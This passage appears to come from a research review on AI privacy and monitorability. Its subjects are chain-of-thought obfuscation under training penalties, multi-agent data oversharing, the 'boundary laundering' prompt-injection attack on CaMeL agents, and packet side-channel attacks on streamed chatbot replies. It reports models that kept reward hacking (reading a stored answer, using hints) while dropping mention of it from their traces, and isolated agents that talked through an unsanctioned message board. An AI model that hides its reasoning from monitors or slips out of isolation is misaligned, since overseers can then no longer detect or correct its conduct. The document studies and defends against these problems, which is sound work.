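The second term is meant to change only the answer, but the same weights generate both the answer and the trace. A change that makes the model less likely to mention the balance in emails may make it less likely to mention the balance anywhere. This is called *parametric* spillover because it happens through the shared parameters, or weights.

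### Mind and Face, and reward targeting

*Mind and Face* uses one model, the mind, to write the trace and another, the face, to write the answer. It is based on an earlier proposal by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. If the mind has weights θ and the face has weights φ, their updates are

mind: [T(y) − P(y)] ∇_θ log p_θ(z | x)

face: [T(y) − P(y)] ∇_φ log p_φ(y | x, z)

Training the face no longer changes the weights that produce the trace, which removes parametric spillover. But the penalty still affects the mind's update, so training still steers the mind away from traces that lead the face to write penalised answers.

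*Reward targeting* removes the penalty from the update for the trace and keeps it in the update for the answer:

T(y) ∇ log p(z | x) + [T(y) − P(y)] ∇ log p(y | x, z)

This deals with conditional spillover, but if a single model writes both the trace and the answer, penalizing the answer still changes the weights that produce the trace.

| Training method | Does the penalty directly discourage some traces? | Does training the answer change the weights that write the trace? |
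| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes |
| Mind and Face | Yes | No |
| Reward targeting | No | Yes |
| Both remedies | No | No |

With both remedies, the mind's update contains only the task reward T. The penalty could still affect the mind indirectly, because T depends on what the face does with the trace. If the face learned to ignore any trace that mentioned the balance, those traces would produce fewer suitable payment dates, and the mind would learn not to mention the balance.

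Both remedies have practical drawbacks. Mind and Face keeps two sets of weights in memory, and the face has to process the whole trace before it can start the answer. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* estimates that this at most doubles the computing required. The paper's runs with the answer-key puzzle took 30% longer, and a smaller face might reduce this. Separate adapters, as in Staged Decoding, might need even fewer resources if training left the rest of the model unchanged.

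Reward targeting needs separate scores for the task and the penalty. If a human rater gives an email one score for both accuracy and discretion, the program has no separate penalty to remove.

Neither remedy keeps secrets out of the answer at run time, and neither does Staged Decoding, because the model that writes the answer still reads the whole trace.

### Three tests of the remedies

A summary of the paper *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* describes tests in three settings. In each, the researchers trained a model without a penalty, with a penalty, with each remedy alone, and with both remedies, averaging ten runs of each. They also ran the penalty's check on the trace, as a measurement that did not affect the reward. A high reward with few detections in the trace indicates spillover.

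The first setting was another puzzle with the answer stored in a script, this time for the larger Qwen3-8B. One penalty targeted the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script, and the other used a language model as a judge. Both caused spillover. The model almost always submitted the stored answer, but its traces less often mentioned reading the script.

In the second, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. For example, one way to do this for (x − 1)²(x + 2), which is simpler than the polynomials in the test, is to multiply it out, differentiate to get 3x² − 3, and factor that into 3(x − 1)(x + 1). The product rule gives the same result without writing 3x² − 3. The penalty applied to answers that contained the fully expanded derivative, which then disappeared from the traces too.

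In the third setting, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B questions with hints such as "My professor told me the correct answer is...". They chose the correct answers at random, so the model could do well only by using the hint. When they penalised answers that mentioned the hint, the model mentioned it much less in its traces but kept using it.

| Setting | Effect of the penalty on the trace | Trace with both remedies | Reward with both remedies |
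| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer stored in a script | Mentions reading the script less often | No spillover | Stays high |
| Factoring a derivative | Expanded derivative vanishes | Expanded derivative mostly returns | Same as with the penalty alone |
| Question with a hint | Mentions the hint much less | Mentions the hint about as often as without a penalty | Close to zero |

The remedies therefore preserved the trace in all three settings, but in the third, using both together made the training nearly useless. In that setting, either remedy alone also kept the hint in the trace and lowered the reward less. Drori and colleagues claim in their abstract to improve both monitorability and task performance over regular training, but this setting does not fit that claim. The reward combines the task score with the penalty, so a total near zero could mean that the model answered wrongly, or that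 it answered correctly but lost its points for mentioning the hint.

The hint setting also shows that one remedy can be enough. By contrast, Mind and Face alone gave mixed results in the group's earlier experiments. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the answer-key puzzle, Mind and Face brought the phrase back into the trace in only five of ten runs. This roughly fits the formula if conditional spillover was still occurring.

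The derivative test is evidence of spillover but not of concealment. A reader commenting on *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* pointed out that a trace without the expanded derivative may record a different method. One of the researchers agreed, and said the setting shows a large change in the model's reasoning. The settings with a script and a hint are better evidence of concealment, because the model could not have succeeded honestly.

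### What small experiments leave uncertain

The researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, listed reasons for caution about the first answer-key experiment. The cheat needed little or no reasoning, the model was trained on only one task, and cheating was the only way to earn a reward. The experimenters had also designed the penalty to encourage concealment. The later paper added more settings but kept the tasks that force a model to cheat, as well as the penalties.

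Shah also suggested that the lower pass rate might mean concealment does not compete well with ordinary behaviour. A longer run weakens this argument. The judge scored, from 0 to 1, how openly the trace discussed reading the script. This score fell from about 0.32 to 0.13 in the original runs. After four times as much training, it was 0.05, and the pass rate had risen to 87%.

Another researcher, Tomek Korbak, expected less spillover in larger models with more training in reasoning. This seems plausible because such models may distinguish more clearly between the trace and the answer. He also warned that penalising one word might just make the model less likely to use that word anywhere. The tests with a judge partly address this objection, since the judge penalised an admission in any wording.

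The models left things out of their traces, but they did not learn to hide reasoning in a code. The group says its results are consistent with earlier work in which models did not conceal reasoning that they had to write down to complete the task. Reading a number from a script takes a single step, which a model can easily omit from its trace. A long calculation would be much harder to omit if the model needed the written steps to do it correctly.

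Evidence from commercial models is less direct. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen reasoning traces during the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no clear loss of monitorability. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored only 1.5% of attempts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts OpenAI's analysis but notes that the overall score might not reveal a rare effect, such as a model no longer mentioning a harmful goal. The review also considers it very plausible that spillover from ordinary training on answers matters more than such accidents. If so, keeping graders away from the trace is sensible but not enough.

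OpenAI's study *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much. But its later *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace, and that better base models can do more reasoning without a trace. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their traces. As models need to write down fewer steps, more tasks may become like the answer-key puzzle, where the model could omit the one step a monitor needed to see.

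## Does dividing work among several agents contain a leak?

A model cannot copy the balance from a trace it never reads, and the same is true of whole agents. If one agent handles the user's bank account and another handles her email, the email agent cannot tell the plumber a balance it has never received.

As with reconstructed reasoning traces, an agent's input limits what it can leak. If the email agent has no other source of information about the balance, its emails can reveal no more about it than the other agents' messages do. If the payments agent sends only "pay on Friday", the email can reveal no more about the balance than the choice of Friday does, though even one bit can do damage. If the payments agent sends the whole bank statement, the email could reveal anything in it.

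### How delegation brings the secret back

In a common arrangement, a *coordinator* agent splits up a task and delegates the parts to *workers*. The coordinator has to predict what information each worker will need. The task may fail if it sends too little, whereas the user probably won't notice if it sends too much.

In an audit of healthcare systems, El Yagoubi and colleagues found a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. They also examined four popular toolkits for building multi-agent systems, none of which filtered messages between agents by default. In one of them, MetaGPT, every agent could see every other agent's messages.

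Dividing work among agents can also help attackers. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) used a single prompt injection to make a multi-agent system leak sensitive data despite its access controls.

### What AgentLeak measured

El Yagoubi and colleagues built AgentLeak to measure this kind of oversharing. It has 1,000 scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task and a "vault" of private fields, typically 29, of which the task needs about three. Two specialists rated every field, and a field counted as necessary only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it.

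Passing on any field of personal data that the task does not require counts as a leak, even if it goes to another agent in the same system. This follows *data minimisation*, the legal principle that an organisation should use and share only the personal data a task requires.

The researchers ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. They discarded 21 runs that timed out or had incomplete records, which left 4,979 paired runs. AgentLeak defines seven channels, but the researchers measured only three of them at full scale:

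| Channel | What it carries | Runs with a leak (two agents) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final output | The answer to the user | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Delegated tasks and their context | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | What the agents store | 46.7% |
| Tool inputs | Arguments sent to outside services | Small sample only |
| Tool outputs | Data that tools return | Not measured at scale |
| Logs | System records, including reasoning | Small sample only |
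| Artifacts | Generated files and stored records | Not measured at scale |

The single agents leaked in 43.2% of their final outputs, so dividing the work was associated with fewer leaks there. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the coordinator also received a more structured version of the task, which may explain part of the improvement.

Of the two-agent runs, 68.9% leaked through at least one of the three channels. The answer contained a leak in 27.2% of runs, and another 41.7% had a clean answer but a leak in the messages or memory. Messages account for almost the whole total. Memory adds nothing to it, because every run with a leak in memory also had one in a message or in the answer.

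El Yagoubi and colleagues write that an audit of final outputs would miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs. Among the runs that leaked, such an audit would miss

41.7 / 68.9 ≈ 61%

All five models leaked more often in their messages than in their answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of its answers and 28.1% of its messages, GPT-4o in 17.2% and 76.8%, and Mistral Large in 47.5% and 96.2%.

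### How far the 68.8% generalises

Half of the scenarios had no attacker, and 69.3% of runs in those scenarios still leaked through messages, compared with 70.6% under weak attacks and 66.3% under strong ones. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of privacy in conversations between agents, criticises AgentLeak for measuring whether someone can extract data rather than whether cooperating agents disclose it inappropriately. That criticism applies more to the benchmark's list of attacks than to these results, because the agents overshared even when no one attacked them.

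The same figures cast doubt on AgentLeak's reported attack success rate of about 80%. An attack counted as successful if any private field leaked through any channel, and most runs leaked without an attack.

In a smaller test of the four toolkits, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked through messages, compared with 68.8% in the main experiment. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main experiment, but the rate there was just as high without attacks. Another of their tests included attacks in two-thirds of its scenarios, and only 31.5% of its runs leaked internally. Something else about the scenarios or the set-up must have mattered, so 68.8% is a poor estimate of the leak rate in multi-agent systems in general.

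The experiment also used only one arrangement, with two agents, and its models all date from 2024.

### Does a message to another agent count as a leak?

El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish a policy breach, a higher risk of exposure, and an actual disclosure to someone unauthorised. They say their benchmark mainly measures policy breaches and the conditions that raise the risk of exposure, and they do not claim that every overshared message is a disclosure.

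Their strict standard is defensible. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR require organisations to minimise internal data use, and an unnecessary copy of a medical record might later end up in a log or reach a compromised agent. Zhou and Zhang likewise require separate permission to share a draft with a reviewing agent. But if one company runs both agents for the same user and deletes the agents' messages afterwards, the information has not reached anyone new.

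If only access by an unauthorised observer counts as a leak, the result depends on who can read the messages:

| Who can read the messages | Two agents | One agent | Which looks safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people allowed to see the whole record | 27.2% | 43.2% | Two agents |
| An outside firm that runs the worker or stores its messages | About 69% | 43.2% | One agent |

(The first row also assumes that only authorised people can read the shared memory.)

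Even this comparison is incomplete, because the single agent's score covers only its final output, not any tool calls or logs. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unnecessary private data to tools in 62% to 86% of them, and the rates for logs were higher. An outside company often runs the tool or stores the log, so under a definition based on access, these leaks could matter more than messages between two agents run by the same company.

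AgentLeak cannot settle the matter because it labels each field by whether the task needs it, not by who may read it.

### Results with labels for who may see what

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of label. Its benchmark has 265 scenarios in which several colleagues share an AI system. Someone scheduling a meeting, for example, may need to know that a colleague is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment.

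They tested eight models in three arrangements. One had a single agent with everyone's data. The other two gave each person an agent that started with only that person's data, and the agents communicated either through a coordinator or directly. All the agents had instructions to prioritise privacy. The averages across the eight models are:

| | One agent | Through a coordinator | Direct messages |
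| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inappropriate items shared | 36.8% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| Restricted items that reached the wrong person's agent | 100% by definition | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| Necessary items gathered | 96.0% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 71.9% | 48.9% | 53.4% |

Gupta and colleagues assume the 100% rather than measuring it. They count every item as exposed when all users share one agent, whether or not the agent reveals it.

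Dividing the data reduced oversharing, but largely because the agents shared less of everything. With direct messages, the proportion of inappropriate items they shared fell by about half compared with a single agent, but the proportion of necessary items also fell by about two-fifths, so the agents were only slightly better at telling the two apart.

These results also show that the problem persists in newer models and when leaks are defined by access. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the better performers, exposed 10.2% of restricted items to the wrong agent when the agents communicated directly. It completed 71.1% of tasks in that setup, compared with 83.3% as a single agent. Some of the violations are debatable, since human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels for who may see an item only 80.6% of the time.

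How often the agent shared private information depended heavily on the type of information. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never shared personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%). But it shared 35.7% of private details attached to a necessary fact, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9% of facts that merely looked relevant. The three types ranked in the same order when several agents divided the work. A coordinator reporting a colleague's absence may therefore well mention her medical appointment, though it is unlikely to mention her hobby.

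Adding memory moved leaks from one channel to another. Gupta and colleagues gave each GPT-5.6 Sol agent a private memory store and access to a shared one. The agents then found more of the information they needed and sent fewer messages. With the strongest privacy instruction, the rate of inappropriate sharing in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, which would have looked like an improvement to a team that monitored only messages. But the share of restricted items that reached the wrong person's agent, by message or through memory, rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the instruction.

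### Filtering messages between agents

A filter on the final answer does not affect messages the agents have already exchanged. In AgentLeak's tests without attacks, one such filter cut leaks in answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. A privacy instruction reduced internal leaks only to 29%.

El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter for the internal channels. It intercepted each message and each write to memory, and masked any private field that the receiving channel was not allowed to carry. They tested it on 120 scenarios:

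| | Without the filter | With the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal leaks | 31.5% | 2.4% |
| Leaks in final outputs | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Tasks completed | 78.6% | 73.9% |

The loss of 4.7 percentage points in task success seems modest enough for a hospital to accept, though the test was small and the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 8.2 points. Most of the extra failures came from tasks in which the agents legitimately needed to share data. A stricter rule that banned agents from sharing any sensitive data with each other reduced task success to between 35% and 65% in a separate set of 50 scenarios.

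Leaks in final outputs hardly changed, presumably because the agent that wrote the answer still had the original record. A filter between agents helps only when the agent receiving the messages does not already have the secret.

The benchmark also gave the filter a list of the private fields and the channels allowed to carry them. In practice, someone would have to make that list for each task. The fields are also hard to recognise. About 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified were paraphrases or similar disclosures that simple pattern matching would miss, such as "being treated for diabetes" instead of a diagnostic code.

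### Separate channels for instructions and data

A filter controls which data may pass between agents. Some designs also control how the receiving agent treats that data, because a worker normally takes the coordinator's message as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how this trust can defeat CaMeL.

They built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which a coordinator could call a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, and the researchers hid an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address:

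1. The database agent fetched the records. Its planner never saw them, so the instruction had no effect.
2. The coordinator's program had a quarantined model summarise the records. The coordinator's planner did not see the summary either.
3. The program inserted the summary into a request to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent's planner read the whole request as coming from its user, and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

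Each agent followed its own rules, but untrusted data became trusted when it crossed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They prove that it can happen in any system of two or more CaMeL agents if some tool returns untrusted data and the agents can include tool results in requests to one another.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request in two. In the plumber's case, the coordinator might make this call:

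```
email_agent(
    message="Send the text in reply to the address in recipient.",
    variables={"recipient": plumber_address, "reply": draft}
)
```

The email agent's planner reads only `message`. As in the two-model pattern, it does not see the values in `variables`, which its program fetches at run time. The interpreter rejects any call whose `message` depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the labels on the variables as they pass between agents.

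To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used ordinary CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. The last two results differ by about nine attacks out of 4,745, so the constructed attack and the proof are better evidence for multi-CaMeL than the benchmark average.

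On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, ordinary CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the further loss was only 0.85 points. Some tasks failed because a worker that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates instead. The coordinator had already written its program, so it used the wrong data without detecting the error.

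This protects against malicious instructions but not against oversharing. A coordinator could put the user's entire bank statement in `variables`, and the email agent's tools and quarantined model could then read it. Because the labels travel with the data, multi-CaMeL could enforce a policy against this, for example by checking that the receiving agent is an authorised reader. But Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without such policies, so their results do not show how well this would work. Multi-CaMeL also covers only systems in which each worker has one coordinator, so it does not yet handle agents that share memory or message one another freely, as the agents in *PiSAs* did.

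Zhou and Zhang's survey also describes SafeFlow, which attaches risk labels to messages, tool events and the agents' own states, then follows those labels through a graph of the whole system. This covers more of the system than a rule for individual calls, but a language model assigns the labels, so its mistakes can let a secret through.

CAPMAS instead gives agents credentials that they can narrow but not widen when they delegate. A coordinator could use one to let a worker fetch three fields from a medical record without forwarding the whole record. The credential would not stop the coordinator from also pasting the record into its message, so the system would still need to check messages.

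These controls work only on the channels they cover. According to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 communicated through an unsanctioned message board. A filter on the approved messages would not have applied to that traffic, so a designer who relies on separate agents also has to check what else they can all read and write.

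## What do size and timing reveal when the content is encrypted?

Even when agents exchange only approved messages, anyone on the network path can record the size and timing of each packet. The proofs for FIDES and LLMbda do not cover this side channel. When the assistant tells the user that she can afford the plumber's invoice, encryption hides the words from her internet provider, but the sizes and timing of the packets still depend on them.

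### How streaming exposes the text

Most chatbots *stream* their answers, sending each token as soon as the model generates it so that the user can start reading. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides what a packet contains but barely disguises its length:

size of encrypted packet = size of text + constant

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that each packet from DeepSeek's chatbot contained a constant 102 bytes plus the token. A 107-byte packet therefore carries a five-character token, and a 109-byte packet carries a seven-character one. DeepSeek splits "severability" into "sever" and "ability", which would produce those two sizes. Many other words would produce them too, but far fewer sentences fit a sequence of several hundred token lengths.

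The gaps between packets also carry information. Some services speed up generation by guessing several tokens ahead and keeping the correct guesses, so predictable phrases tend to arrive in larger bursts.

The network company Cloudflare says an attack that uses token lengths works only if the chat is streaming and the attacker can capture its traffic, for instance on a public network or inside an internet provider. The attacker sends nothing to the victim, so she has nothing to notice. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that an attack of this kind published in 2024 reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

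### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether an observer could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic. They chose the legality of money laundering, wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model, and sent each version 100 times to 28 models from providers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and Mistral. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

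A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the attacker flags every conversation that scores above some threshold. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target topic, and *recall* is the share of conversations about that topic that the attacker flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The study's measure, AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about the share of target conversations in the data, which was nearly half here.

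Seventeen of the 28 models had an AUPRC above 97%. Almost nobody outside the laboratory asks about money laundering, so this score does not mean that a flagged conversation has a 97% chance of being about it.

Suppose a classifier catches half of the target conversations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. On 10,000 conversations of each kind, it flags 5,000 correctly and 10 wrongly:

5,000 / (5,000 + 10) ≈ 99.8% precision

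Now let the same classifier watch a million conversations, of which 100 are about the topic. It flags 50 of those and about 1,000 others:

50 / (50 + 1,000) ≈ 4.8% precision

The classifier is no worse than before, but about 19 of every 20 people it flags asked about something else.

McDonald and Bar Or projected their own results to a similar setting, with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about the topic:

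| Model and provider | AUPRC | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, from OpenAI | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, from Microsoft | 93.4% | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
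| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

A single false alarm could explain GPT-4.1 mini's drop in projected precision from 100% to 10.5%. If the test contained a fifth of the Quora questions, about 2,340, one false alarm among them would give a projected precision of exactly 10.5% at 50% recall. The 100% figure would then mean only that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of that size. That result is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of about one in 800, and at that rate fewer than 2% of flags would be correct at 20% recall.

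Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes the result as "no false alarms" but warns that the figures are projections. The warning deserves more weight, because the experiment was too small to show how confident an observer could be about one person among many thousands, although it does show that traffic reveals the topic.

An actual observer might also do better than the researchers did. In a larger test on GPT-4o with 121,111 captured conversations, the classifiers were still improving with more data. The researchers tested only single questions, whereas an internet provider could watch the same customer for months. Several flags on one customer would be stronger evidence than one, unless some harmless habit kept triggering the same mistake.

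### Rebuilding the conversation

The NetEcho attack tries to recover the text as well as the topic. It works out from the traffic how many tokens arrive in each burst and how many characters they contain. This can work even when a service puts several tokens in one packet. For example, DeepSeek's service for developers added about 264 bytes of overhead per token, so a packet of 804 bytes held three tokens with 12 characters between them (804 − 3 × 264 = 12).

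The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker signs up for the same application, sends it thousands of prompts, and saves each conversation with its traffic.
2. A classifier trained on these examples guesses the topic of the victim's conversation, and a search finds saved conversations with similar traffic.
3. A language model on the attacker's computer writes an answer in the style of those examples, using only tokens whose lengths fit the victim's traffic.
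4. A reasoning model guesses the prompt from the answer and the examples.
5. The attacker sends the guessed prompts to the application, keeps the one whose traffic best matches the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on medical questions and legal clauses, with ten possible topics in each set. How much the traces revealed depended on the service. For medical questions to DeepSeek's chatbot, burst counts alone identified the topic 73% of the time, and adding character lengths raised this to 98%. For GPT-4o's developer service, burst counts alone did no better than chance (11%), but the two together reached 73%.

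On average, the full attack succeeded on 95% of conversations, counting any reconstruction at least 50% similar to the original as a success. That threshold was easy to meet for the medical set, because its prompts all followed much the same pattern. The saved prompts found in step 2 already averaged 0.94 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, and the finished reconstructions scored between 0.94 and 0.96. The legal prompts are a better test because they had less in common. Their average rose from 0.47 for the saved prompts to between 0.54 and 0.58 for the reconstructions, which was an improvement but still far from recovering the original prompts.

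The attacker also has to know which application the victim is using and have a list of likely topics. A larger test used 100 legal topics of very unequal popularity. The attack still succeeded on 88% to 98% of conversations, but the attacker again knew the list in advance.

The model may invent the actual secret, as with a reconstructed reasoning trace. The balances £4,210 and £3,975 have the same number of characters, so packet sizes are unlikely to distinguish them. A diagnosis is easier to infer because its name may have a distinctive length and the diagnosis affects the rest of the answer.

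### Padding, batching and injected packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was both highly vulnerable and unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | What it hides | Cost | What an observer can still see | AUPRC before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add random text to each packet (padding) | The exact length of each token | Some bandwidth | Timing and the number of packets | 97.5% → 92.9% |
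| Send five tokens at a time (batching) | Individual lengths and gaps | Text appears in jumps | The size and timing of each batch | 98.2% → 94.8% |
| Add fake packets at random intervals (injection) | Which packets carry text | Two to three times the traffic | The overall shape, partly blurred | 98.1% → 93.3% |

They measured padding on live traffic from Microsoft's service, and simulated the other two defences on traffic they had already captured from OpenAI's.

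Even falls of a few points of AUPRC can make a large difference when the topic is rare. In the earlier table, GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% and 93.4% with two different providers. At 20% recall, the projected precision was 100% for one and 1.5% for the other. This helps explain why McDonald and Bar Or call padding a partial defence but think it probably removes the practical risk from current attacks. A better classifier could make the risk practical again.

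Batching worked much better for most of the other models they simulated, and they could not explain why GPT-4o mini was an exception. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports typical gaps between packets of 19 to 52 milliseconds across ten open models, so waiting for five tokens would take only between a tenth and a quarter of a second. But batching alone does not guarantee safety, since Claude 3 Haiku already sent about six tokens at a time and still scored 91.2%.

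NetEcho's results suggest that how well padding works depends on how the service generates text. Padding hides character lengths but not burst counts. An attacker would therefore have to guess topics for GPT-4o, but could still identify 54% to 73% of them for DeepSeek. In simulations, injecting 20% more packets barely affected accuracy in four of six tests. Doubling the number of packets reduced accuracy to between 12% and 39%, where chance was 10%.

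A defence also has to cover every connection. The company that runs the user's assistant might receive padded text from its model provider, then stream it to her browser one token at a time without padding. The provider's padding protects the link between the two companies, but someone on the user's Wi-Fi can still see the token lengths. Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in applications built with common web toolkits.

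Some outputs don't need streaming. Nobody is waiting to read the plumber's email as the model writes it, so the program could request the whole text at once and have the service pad it to a fixed size. An observer could still measure the total time and count the calls to the model.

### Constant-rate traffic

The program could instead send packets of one fixed size at fixed intervals, filling them with dummy data when the model has produced nothing new. If every answer also takes the same total time, all answers look identical on the network, so the traffic has the same distribution whatever the secret is, as noninterference requires for this observer.

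The extra bandwidth comes from treating every answer like the longest one. If the program sends a 1,000-byte packet 20 times a second and allows two minutes for each answer, every answer uses 2.4 megabytes. Streaming a 400-token answer normally, with DeepSeek's 102 bytes of overhead per packet, uses about 43 kilobytes, less than a fiftieth as much. Smaller or less frequent packets would save bandwidth but delay the text when the model is generating quickly.

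Stopping the traffic early would avoid most of the overhead but reveal roughly how long the answer was. If the traffic could end at any of eight fixed times, its duration would carry up to three bits. Tamaraw, a defence designed to hide which websites people visit, makes a similar compromise. It fixes the packet rate and pads the total to a whole number of blocks. According to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026), this puts a provable upper limit on an attacker's accuracy.

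The observer also learns when the user asked something, unless the system sends packets constantly. At 20 packets a second, this would take about 1.7 gigabytes a day for each user.

Partial timing defences can introduce new signals. *Mirage* (2026), which deals with a different timing attack, points out that if a service delays only the first token, later tokens pile up and come out in a telltale burst. Lower-overhead defences against website tracking have also failed once attackers improved. *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) gives the example of WTF-PAD, which added less than 60% to the traffic but was defeated by a later deep-learning attack. NetShaper, a more recent system, puts a formal limit on leakage, which designers can tighten by accepting more overhead, but the limit weakens as an observer collects more traffic about the same secret.

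### What providers changed, and whether the results still hold

McDonald and Bar Or collected all their main results before providers responded. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI's fix adds a field of random characters to each piece of streamed text, and Microsoft adopted the same method. According to OpenAI's developer documentation (*Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*), the padding is on by default, but developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network.

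The 2025 scores are therefore out of date for those services. Zhang and colleagues did not attack the chatbots run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which they say already combined padding with batching, so their success rates do not apply to those chatbots either.

The side channel still exists. In their September 2026 benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues sorted prompts into six categories, such as coding or summarising, using only the size and timing of the encrypted responses. Their classifier was right on 67.4% of prompts it had not seen, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They ran the models on their own server and did not test padding, so the result is evidence about unprotected services and does not show how well the providers' repairs work.

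They also captured the traffic between teams of agents and the language model the agents used. With ten possible tasks, a classifier identified the team's task about 85% of the time. With traffic from only one agent, it was right 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. Splitting the user's affairs between a payments agent and an email agent may keep her balance out of the plumber's inbox, but an observer of either agent's traffic might still work out what kind of job the agents are doing. Padding alone would not prevent this. When the researchers removed every feature based on size, the classifier still identified the task more than half the time from the timing of the agents' calls.
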